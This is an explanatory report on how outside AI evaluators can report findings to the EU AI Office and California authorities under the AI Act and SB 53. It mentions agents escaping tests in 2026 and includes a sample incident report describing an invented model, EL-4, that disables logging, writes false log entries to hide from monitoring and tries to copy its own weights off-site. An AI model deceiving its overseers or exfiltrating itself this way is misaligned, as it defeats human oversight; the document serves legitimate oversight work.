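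The panel may also be unable to issue an alert about a model still in development, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that an alert about such a model was invalid, although the panel could still raise the problem informally.

#### The panel's record so far

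The Commission's accounts of the panel's work do not mention any qualified alerts. Article 90 does not require the Commission to announce them, so the panel may have issued one privately. Its advisory work has been more visible so far. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every instance in which the companies' models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

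This suggests that getting a question into a request for information is a more realistic aim than an alert. One well-informed member may be able to do that without winning 31 votes. At the November meeting, the AI Office also invited members to propose topics for the panel's future work, and the panel discussed its initial work on cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. An evaluator with evidence on one of those subjects has a good reason to get in touch now.

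### Letters and informal contact

Any person or organisation can write to the AI Office. The office does not need a formal complaint to open an investigation, so a letter with strong evidence could prompt one. But the sender has no right to an assessment of the alleged breach or to updates on it. EU citizens who write to an EU institution have a treaty right to a reply, though an acknowledgement would satisfy it.

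A letter also lacks the whistleblower tool's secure inbox. A firm that wants to protect an anonymous employee should be careful about sending a letter at all, because if it writes about a test in the same week as the employee's report, the developer may connect the two.

Evaluation organisations can also meet the office's staff at workshops. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop in July 2026 where the office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office plans another workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks what rights such evaluators should have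 to publish their findings and on what grounds a developer could delay publication.

These meetings are unsuitable for disclosing a confidential result, especially since the January workshop will draw on developers' views. But they help an organisation find out who handles its subject, and a letter from a known and respected evaluator is probably more likely to get attention. An organisation that takes part in the workshop could also propose giving every embedded evaluator a contractual right to report to the AI Office.

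National authorities offer an indirect route. Recital 162 envisages that a market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a developer. If a flaw in a model causes problems in another company's product, an evaluator can complain to the national authority about the product and suggest that it ask the AI Office to investigate, though the authority decides whether to do so.

### No formal complaint for evaluation organisations

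An evaluation organisation with no product of its own has no formal way to complain that a developer has broken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, even if it has the best available evidence of a breach of Article 55. It is neither an individual nor a downstream provider, and the public complaints tool excludes complaints about those rules.

The organisation's staff can partly fill this gap by using the whistleblower tool. This gets the evidence to the right office, but it makes one employee responsible for what may be the organisation's considered judgement. The tool is also less useful when the organisation tested only a public product, because its staff may have no professional connection to the developer.

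One reason to limit formal complaints to downstream providers is that they depend on developers for technical information and can suffer directly when a developer breaks the rules. Another is that the AI Office might spend much of its time on weak complaints if anyone could file one. But the second is a poor argument for excluding specialist evaluators, because there are few of them. The office selected only 20 organisations for its July workshop, and it describes external evaluators as a key element in assessing and reducing systemic risks.

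The Commission could probably close much of the gap without changing the law. Article 89(1) lets the AI Office take the necessary actions to monitor developers' compliance, which should include opening a reporting channel for evaluators. The proposed scoring system could help determine who may use it. Evaluators would still lack the statutory right to complain, which downstream providers have, but the office could promise to acknowledge their reports, examine them and reply by a set date, as it already does for whistleblowers.

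### Routes by type of evaluator

The table is for findings about general-purpose models. If a finding also shows that a developer's own product breaks a rule on AI systems, any of these evaluators can use the complaints tool as well.

| Evaluator | Best route | Alternative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation firm with no product of its own | An employee uses the whistleblower tool | Letter to the AI Office; published evidence to a panel member | The firm itself has no right to complain |
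| Evaluation firm with a product built on the model | Downstream-provider complaint, if the firm is free to disclose the evidence | An employee uses the whistleblower tool | The developer can see who complained |
| Evaluation firm's employee | Whistleblower tool | Ask the firm to write to the AI Office | The evidence may reveal who sent it |
| Self-employed tester working for a developer | Whistleblower tool | Published evidence to a panel member | The evidence may reveal who sent it |
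| Researcher with free access under the Code | Whistleblower tool, after asking whether they are eligible | Publish, then write to the AI Office or a panel member | Professional connection is arguable |
| Researcher using only the public product | Publish, then write to the AI Office or a panel member | Give the evidence to a downstream provider | No right to an assessment |
| Government tester | Official contact between the tester's institute and the AI Office | Whistleblower tool, if the institute will not act | The testing agreement or secrecy rules may limit disclosure |
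| Evaluator working outside the EU under a non-EU contract | Same as for an equivalent evaluator in the EU | Same as for an equivalent evaluator in the EU | Probably no EU protection from retaliation |

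## What the AI Office can do with a report

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can question the developer, test the model, order changes to it, restrict its supply in the EU and impose a fine, whichever route a report takes. The Act does not require the office to take any of these steps, however strong the evaluator's evidence.

The powers are in Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in their current form. The European Commission, which makes the formal decisions, adds the procedure for evaluations and fines in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). That regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

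Suppose a tester reports that a released model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and that the developer knew this before launch but added no safeguards. The tester has attached dated test results.

### Assessment and dialogue

The office first decides whether to pursue the report. It has promised to reply to whistleblowers and to examine downstream providers' complaints, but it has not promised either group an investigation. A qualified alert from the scientific panel carries more authority, but it does not oblige the Commission to act. The Commission "may" use its powers after informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states. National authorities can also ask the Commission to act on a model, and the AI Act sets no deadline for an answer. If they ask about an AI system that the office supervises, the office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

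If the office takes the report seriously, it will probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as a first choice, and says the office may use its formal powers if those dialogues are not enough. An official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* promised "constructive dialogue" while monitoring concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens.

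Talks can fix a problem quickly, since a developer may prefer adding a missing safeguard to arguing about it. But the tester has no right to take part or to correct what the developer says. The report should therefore anticipate the developer's likely answers, such as that the dangerous information was already on the internet.

Under the act, the office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. In a dialogue about corrective measures, the developer can offer commitments. If these address a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The case can then end without a finding that anyone broke the law, and the tester has no right to comment on the commitments. Testers may therefore want to propose a specific remedy in the original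 report, along with a way to test whether it has worked.

The office's small staff limits how many reports it can pursue. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) puts the number working on AI safety at 40. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Omnibus now requires adequate resources for the office, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The office is probably more likely to pursue a short report that an official can check in an afternoon than a long one.

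### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

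A developer that refuses to answer, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine even if it has broken no other rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, made this point to the technology news site The Next Web. The developer also remains responsible for answers its lawyers send for it.

A good report therefore helps the office ask questions whose answers it can check. In the biological-weapons example, the office could ask the developer for every test result on that subject it received before launch. The office could then check the answer against the tester's copy to see whether the developer had left out the tester's results. An omission might be easier to prove than the original failure to reduce the risk.

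The tester should list the relevant documents, their dates and who at the company has them. The report should also mention any logs that the developer will soon delete. The office can order companies to preserve data about AI systems, but Articles 88 to 94 contain no such power for models, so it would have to request the logs before the developer deleted them.

Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more information requests and will have to give more detailed answers. A report about one of these companies may therefore lead to a formal request sooner.

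### Testing the model itself

Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check compliance, if the developer's answers to a request for information were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. "In particular" implies that an alert is not required. An investigation of systemic risks also doesn't require a suspected breach or an earlier request for information, so the office could test a dangerous capability even if the developer had handled it lawfully.

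The implementing regulation gives the office much better access than most outside evaluators get. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees ...". The Commission can also set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot obstruct the tests with a very slow connection.

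The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the developer could see the office's questions, work out what the report alleged and perhaps identify the tester. It could also train the model to refuse those questions.

To help the office repeat a result, the tester should supply the exact prompts, settings, tools, number of attempts and model version. The developer may have changed the public version since the test, so the report should ask the office to obtain the earlier one.

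Before August 2026, the office depended on developers' cooperation. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Developers now risk a fine if they refuse, though imposing one also takes time.

### Past contracts and independence

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so an outside evaluator could work on a case directly. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call.

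When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with the developer concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. So a contract to test models for Google counts when the Commission wants to evaluate an OpenAI model. The rule refers to contractual relationships without mentioning payment, so an unpaid access agreement probably counts too. The Commission must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and previous appointments to evaluate models on its behalf.

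None of these links automatically disqualifies an expert. An automatic ban would exclude many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models, including some on the scientific panel. But the developer may object to an appointment, and a recent contract is an obvious ground for objecting.

Suppose an evaluation firm's last contract with any developer ends on 30 September 2026. If the Commission plans an evaluation for March 2027, it must take the contract into account. If the evaluation starts in October 2027, the contract falls outside the minimum period, though "at least" allows the Commission to look further back. A firm that wants this work may need to turn down developers' contracts for a year, which few firms can afford.

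Appointing the evaluator who made the original report would also be controversial, because the developer could say that the evaluator had already made up their mind. Appointed experts must keep what they learn confidential, so an evaluator who wants to publish more about the model should think carefully before accepting.

### Ordering changes or withdrawal

Article 93 refers to "requesting" measures, but a developer that does not comply can face a fine, so the requests are orders in practice. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may require a developer to:

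- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the office's own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission would therefore normally need an evaluation under Article 92 before ordering new safeguards against biological misuse. The tester's results could justify starting that evaluation but could not replace it.

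Oddly, the text does not require an evaluation before a model is restricted or withdrawn, even though that is a much harsher measure. The Commission would still have to show that the measure was necessary and appropriate, and would be unwise to defend it in court without having tested the model itself.

A withdrawal or recall would be fairly simple for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer could switch off access from the EU. It would achieve much less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people could keep running their copies. The measures apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep offering the model elsewhere.

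### Interim measures

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order urgent measures, including stopping a model from reaching the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach.

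This is probably the most useful power for an evaluator who learns of an imminent release. The report should give the planned release date, identify the duty the developer has broken, and put the best evidence on the first page. The Commission needs an apparent infringement as well as an urgent risk, so a dangerous test result is not enough by itself.

A developer might challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures in court. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention such measures, and the developer could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create them. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the procedural regulation only lets it do so sooner. The Commission's argument is harder to make before a model is released, when it may be unclear whether the developer had any duty yet that it could have breached.

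### Fines and closing a case

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently breached the act, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a measure under Article 93. In the biological-weapons example, proof that the developer received the results before launch would help show at least negligence. The Commission must take commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets the fine.

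Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. The period restarts if the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed 10 years, not counting time in court. A tester whose confidentiality obligations expire after two years may therefore still be in time to report.

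If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision. If the proceedings followed a downstream provider's complaint, the Commission must first let the provider give its views. No other reporter has this right, not even a whistleblower whose evidence started the case. A downstream provider has it only if its complaint led to proceedings.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its binding commitments or has supplied misleading information, if the measures prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. An evaluator who disagrees with a closure can therefore retest the model and send the new results.

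A fine is unlikely soon. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The table shows what the office must do at each step and what the reporter can expect to hear. Reporters can also track their report's progress through the whistleblower tool's inbox, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, but the AI Act does not specify how much detail they should receive.

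| Step | Must or may | What the reporter is told |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the report | May investigate; has promised to examine downstream complaints | Whistleblowers get an acknowledgement and later feedback; others have no right to an assessment |
| Dialogue with the developer | May | No right to be told |
| Information request | May | No right to be told |
| Evaluation | May, but must consult the AI Board first | No right to the results |
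| Interim measures | May | No right to be told |
| Measures or binding commitments | May | No right to comment |
| Fine | May, but must hear the developer first | No right to comment |
| Closing proceedings without a fine | Must, if there are no grounds for a fine | A downstream provider whose complaint led to the case can comment first |
| Access to the reporter's documents | Must give the developer access to documents cited in its preliminary findings, subject to redactions | The Commission must say that the developer may get access |

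### What the developer can see

A developer facing a fine has a right to examine the evidence against it, which may include an outside evaluator's documents. Under Article 9(2) of the implementing regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents for proceedings "agree" that the Commission may grant access to those documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers but not from outside evaluators, so almost anything an evaluator sends will be voluntary. Article 9(2) refers to documents obtained for proceedings that the Commission has opened, and it is unclear how it applies to material received earlier, so an evaluator should assume that an initial report will end up in the case file.

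The developer gets access to the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The developer itself then receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. A small group of its outside lawyers, outside economists and outside technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they must not pass the documents or their contents to anyone outside the group. They can ask the Commission to release more material to the developer, but it may agree only if the release is indispensable to the developer's defence.

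#### Redactions

The Commission may ask the person who supplied a document to mark the confidential parts, justify each confidentiality claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe what was removed. If they don't, the Commission may treat the document as containing nothing confidential. If it disagrees with a claim, it must warn them before disclosing the information, and they have one week to object. If they object, it can still order disclosure, but must give at least another week's notice.

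An anonymous whistleblower who checks the tool's inbox once a month could miss the one week allowed for objections. It is safer to send a redacted copy with the original report and check the inbox every few days.

Redactions hide information from the developer but usually not from its outside advisers. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may also withhold all or part of a document from those advisers. To do so, it must find that the likely harm to the person who supplied the document outweighs the document's importance to the developer's defence. An evaluator who wants this protection should explain the specific harm they expect. For example, "Only two people ran this test, and the developer is our largest client" is a better reason than a general fear of retaliation.

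The agreement to file access should not count as consent to reveal a whistleblower's name, because the Whistleblower Directive separately protects the whistleblower's identity and the implementing regulation cannot override it. But the directive allows some exceptions for the rights of defence, and a document can identify its author without naming them.

The developer can use documents from the file only in the same proceedings or in related cases about the AI Act. It normally could not use them in a lawsuit against the tester for breach of a confidentiality agreement. This protection is useful, but the developer could still quietly decline to renew the tester's contract.

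#### What to leave out

An evaluator should not send a bank of secret test questions unless the office needs it, because the developer's technical advisers may see it. A sample and an offer to show officials the rest will often be enough. The evaluator should also remove confidential results about other developers' models. The scientific panel's internal documents have stronger protection, since the developer has no right of access to them. But the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement, so sending evidence through a panel member does not guarantee secrecy.

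### Older and unreleased models

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Until then, the Commission will struggle to fine a developer for neglecting its duties on one of these older models, or to find the infringement needed for interim measures. The AI Office is more likely to be able to evaluate the model, because it can investigate a systemic risk without alleging a breach. A report about an older model should therefore emphasise the danger and ask for an evaluation.

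Lawyers disagree about whether the office can act on models that a developer has not released. A developer arguing that the office cannot would rely mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before release. The developer could also point out that the act applies to companies that place a model "on the market", which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. A model that never leaves the company does not obviously meet that description.

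The question became urgent after agents at several companies broke out of tests in 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the resulting cases as a test of whether the act covers such escapes. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

There are four main arguments for covering at least some unreleased models:

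- **The model may count as already released.** Because the Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as the same model, an unreleased version is arguably on the market if another version is.
- **Internal use may be enough.** Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that a model kept in-house is outside the act. Recital 97 supports this by exempting purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
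- **The developer may have assessed its risks badly.** People familiar with the Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.
- **The test may have taken place in real-world conditions.** Article 2(8) does not exclude this kind of testing. But the act's definition describes deliberate tests outside a laboratory or simulation, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

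The argument about versions is probably the most useful to evaluators, because developers often build several products from one pre-training run. It also makes a developer's position awkward if it calls a new release an old model to benefit from the 2027 deadline, then denies that its unreleased versions are on the market. But the argument does not help with the first version from a new pre-training run, which may be what a contracted evaluator is testing.

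Stanciuc reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, so courts had no decision on a breach to review. Until a court settles the matter, an evaluator reporting on an unreleased model should mention any released version from the same training run and say whether it has the same flaw. The evaluator should also say if the developer already uses the unreleased model to run a public service. An evaluator who doesn't know can suggest that the office ask the developer.

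### Inspections and daily penalties

The AI Omnibus gave the office stronger powers in July 2026, but only over AI systems. The omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. They can also impose penalties on a company of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate or comply.

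These powers cover the systems that the office supervises under Article 75, including a developer's own chatbot. The omnibus did not amend Articles 88 to 94 or 101, so the office cannot use the new powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" where it explains how to set a fine, but it only lets the Commission impose fines. A developer that withholds documents about a model therefore risks one large fine at the end of a case, but no daily penalty before then.

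The distinction matters less if a finding also concerns a product. Suppose an evaluator shows that a developer's chatbot manipulates vulnerable users in a way that Article 5 prohibits, and that the underlying model has dangerous capabilities. The office could inspect the company's European premises over the chatbot. It could use what it found only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include the rules on models.

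The office could not safely use a weak complaint about a chatbot as a pretext to search for evidence about a model. It must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice. The office can inspect premises only in the EU, but many of the records that would prove a breach may be in California.

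## Reporting in California and what the state can do

California splits the work that the AI Office does alone between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents from anyone, and the attorney general enforces SB 53. An evaluator with evidence of an incident should normally start with Cal OES. Evidence of a broken framework promise or a misleading statement should go to the attorney general.

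### The public incident form

SB 53 requires Cal OES to give developers and members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The act does not define "member of the public" or limit the term to individuals or Californians, so an evaluation firm in London should be able to file in its own name. This is simpler than in the EU, where one of the firm's employees would have to report through the whistleblower tool.

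The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees, links to a secure online portal. Large developers also use this portal to submit summaries of the risks from internal use.

The incident form must ask for four things:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
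3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Cal OES can ask for more than the four items. They do not include the reporter's name, so the act itself does not require reporters to identify themselves.

#### A sample report

Suppose an evaluation firm is reviewing activity logs at an invented company, Example Labs, and finds that a model called EL-4 hid some of its actions from the company. The firm gives Example Labs the evidence on 10 February 2027. Its contract allows confidential reports to state authorities, and on 1 March it files this one:

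> Date: 8 February 2027.
>
> Why the incident qualifies: EL-4 deceived its developer to subvert the developer's monitoring. It switched off logging on a server and wrote false entries to cover the gap. It was doing routine maintenance at the time, and nobody had designed the task to elicit deception. While unmonitored, it tried to copy its own weights to a server outside the company. This demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk because, according to Example Labs' system card, EL-4 could carry out a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage without human help.
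>
> What happened: EL-4 disabled the logs at 02:10 and restored them at 02:50. A firewall blocked the transfer of the weights. We know of no injury or damage. We found the false entries by comparing them with a backup log, and we can supply both.
>
> Internal use: Yes, EL-4 was maintaining the company's own servers.
>
> Other information: Example Labs has had this evidence since 10 February. Please check whether it has reported the incident. Please keep our identity confidential.

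The second answer matters most because Cal OES decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report. An evaluator should therefore match the facts to every part of the definition and not expect an official to do it. The sample does this for deception, monitoring, the evaluation exclusion and catastrophic risk. Its case for catastrophic risk is the weakest, since the firewall worked and a sceptical official might conclude that the company's controls had held. The reference to the company's own system card makes that conclusion harder to defend.

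Cal OES can act on the request to check for a developer's report in a few minutes. If Example Labs discovered the incident on 10 February, its 15 days to report it ended on 25 February. If it filed no report, that would suggest a violation, which Cal OES could pass to the attorney general. Mentioning the suspected violation may also help the firm's staff claim federal trade-secret immunity, which does not cover a report that only describes a danger.

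If people are in immediate danger, the evaluator should call the police or another emergency service before filling in the form. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES in such cases.

#### How confidential a report is

Cal OES invites people to submit incidents "confidentially", but the act protects incident reports less than it protects developers' summaries of internal use. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The act has no such rule for incident reports, although it exempts them from public-records requests.

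Cal OES may also pass an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the risk of retaliation against the person who reported the incident. An evaluator who gives their name should therefore ask Cal OES to remove it before sharing the report, and keep identifying details out of the description of the incident.

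### "Shall review" and "may review"

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. A California court can order an official to perform a mandatory duty, but it will not normally tell an official how to exercise discretion. An evaluator whose report nobody reads is therefore unlikely to have a legal remedy.

The difference also affects the public record, because from January 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. If it receives 40 reports from evaluators and reviews three, the other 37 need not appear in the figures. If those are left out, readers could not tell whether outsiders had reported few incidents or Cal OES had not reviewed most of their reports.

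Cal OES must review a developer's report, but the review may be cursory. The act does not define "review", and Cal OES does not have to investigate, reach a conclusion or reply to anyone. Still, an official at least has to read the report. An evaluator can try to benefit from this by giving the developer written notice before reporting to Cal OES. If the developer then reports the incident, Cal OES must review that report and can use the evaluator's report to check it.

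#### The case for discretion

Anyone who has used a chatbot can file a report, and most people have no way of knowing whether a model has deceived its developer. Many reports will probably describe rude or wrong answers, or chatbots that claim to be conscious. Others may be malicious, such as those from a competitor or an investor betting against a company who wants to start an official inquiry. Developers are less likely to overwhelm Cal OES, because there are few of them and they gain nothing from reporting events that don't qualify.

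Cal OES also has few people for this work. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year to set up both SB 53 reporting mechanisms, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). In March 2026, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving the proposal open, so the final figures may differ.

If the public filed 5,000 reports in a year and each took half an hour to review, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, or about 70% of two people's working time. That would leave them little time for developers' reports and internal-use summaries, which are more likely to contain something serious.

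#### The case against it for expert evaluators

These arguments are much weaker for specialist evaluators. There are few of them, they can supply evidence that an official can check, and a false report would damage the reputation their business depends on. Cal OES could review all their reports without taking on thousands of other reports.

An outside evaluator's report is most valuable when the developer has not filed one. A developer that decides an event does not qualify will send nothing, so the evaluator's report may be the only one Cal OES receives, yet the law does not require Cal OES to review it. If the developer does report the event, Cal OES must review that report, but it then has less need of the evaluator's.

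The Legislature was trying to combine reports from developers and users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. The group favoured mandatory reporting by developers alongside voluntary reporting by users because the combination "maximally grows the evidence base". Voluntary reports add to the evidence only if somebody reads them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the goal of a reporting system and who submits reports as separate design choices. California lets anyone submit a report but has not committed to learning from these reports.

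Cal OES can reasonably choose which reports from the public to review, but it should limit that discretion for evaluators. It does not need a new law, since "may review" allows it to review every report that meets a published standard. The best standard would be the quality of the evidence: an identified model, a date, logs or transcripts, and an explanation of how the event meets the definition. A list of approved organisations would be easier to run, but would exclude independent researchers who find something serious.

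Cal OES still has time to adopt such a rule. Ziosi and colleagues include sorting incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, one of their co-authors, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied the problem.

### Going to the attorney general

An evaluator who suspects a violation of SB 53 can contact the attorney general's office through its whistleblower hotline or make an ordinary complaint.

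#### The whistleblower hotline

California had a whistleblower hotline long before SB 53. Under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, the attorney general must take calls from "persons" with information about possible violations of state or federal law, and refer those calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. During the initial review, officials must keep the information confidential, including the identities of the caller and any employer the caller names.

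SB 53 lets covered employees use this hotline for any report that the act protects, including a warning of catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law.

Most outside evaluators are probably not covered employees. The committee's analysis supports this reading, noting that late amendments removed contractors and concluding that "red-teamers or auditors" have no protection under the act. But the hotline's own law refers to "persons", so an evaluator should still be able to call about a suspected violation. The call would receive the same confidentiality during the initial review. It would not protect the evaluator from retaliation, because that protection depends on the laws that apply to their work.

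The promise of confidentiality covers only the initial review. A caller should ask when that stage ends and whether the office will consult them before it contacts the developer.

#### Ordinary complaints

Anyone else can write to the attorney general or complain through the office's Public Inquiry Unit. SB 53 does not provide a special form for this or require the attorney general to respond. Before filing, an evaluator should check whether the office may forward the complaint to the company.

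To make a complaint, the evaluator must identify a duty and show that the developer failed to perform it. Unlike an incident report, a complaint doesn't require evidence that anything dangerous happened. The table shows what to send where.

| Evidence | Where to send it | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident | Cal OES | The four required items, with the facts matched to the definition |
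| An incident that the developer appears not to have reported in time | Cal OES and the attorney general | Proof of when the developer learned of it |
| A broken promise in a frontier AI framework | Attorney general | The exact promise, the version in force at the time, and evidence of what the developer did |
| A false or misleading statement | Attorney general | A saved copy of the statement, and dated proof that the developer had reason to know better |
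| A missing or incomplete transparency report | Attorney general | The model's release date and a saved copy of what the developer published |
| A danger with no incident or violation | No dedicated route, except the hotline for covered employees | The test results, and any other law that may apply |

Saved copies matter because a developer may change the framework or system card on its website within hours of a complaint becoming public. An evaluator who has only a link may then be unable to prove what the developer promised in the earlier version.

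If an event is both an incident and a violation, the evaluator should file with both offices and mention each report in the other. Cal OES can pass a report to the attorney general but does not have to. LawAI recommends that the two offices work closely together and obtain specialist expertise, which suggests that an evaluator should not assume they already do either.

The attorney general will probably have more staff for SB 53 than Cal OES will. The budget proposal included eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads. Those staff would have to do everything the act requires of the department, so probably only some would assess complaints.

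### What Cal OES can do with a report

The act expressly allows Cal OES to review a report, pass it on and count it in yearly totals. It does not give the office power to demand answers from a developer, inspect a model, order a new safeguard or stop a release. LawAI concludes that Cal OES "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior".

Cal OES could ask Example Labs for its logs, and the company might agree to stay on good terms with the state. Under SB 53, unlike under the AI Act, the company would not risk a fine by refusing.

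Passing a report on can still be useful in an emergency. Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters and oversees its system for assessing threats, so it knows which hospitals, utilities or police forces to warn. If an evaluator reports that an AI agent is attacking water companies, the office may be able to help the companies defend themselves, even without power over the agent's developer. It can do much less about a model that has deceived its developer but has not yet harmed anyone.

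Cal OES may receive fewer reports from developers in future. SB 53 lets it designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. Developers can then choose to comply with that document instead, even if it does not require them to report to California. A developer that does so but fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. Cal OES might learn of the failure only from an outsider, which is another reason for Cal OES to review evaluators' reports.

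### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. An evaluator cannot bring the case instead, even with conclusive evidence and a developer that admits the facts. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if a large developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires, or produces one that does not comply;
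- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

Suppose a large developer releases a model without the monitoring it promised in its framework, states in the system card that the monitoring is running, and then fails to report an incident. Those are three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. The attorney general might argue that each day without monitoring was a separate violation, so 100 days could cost $100 million. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide.

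On the narrower count, the penalty is small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can face one, while the AI Act's maximum is at least 3%. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both to answer opponents' concerns.

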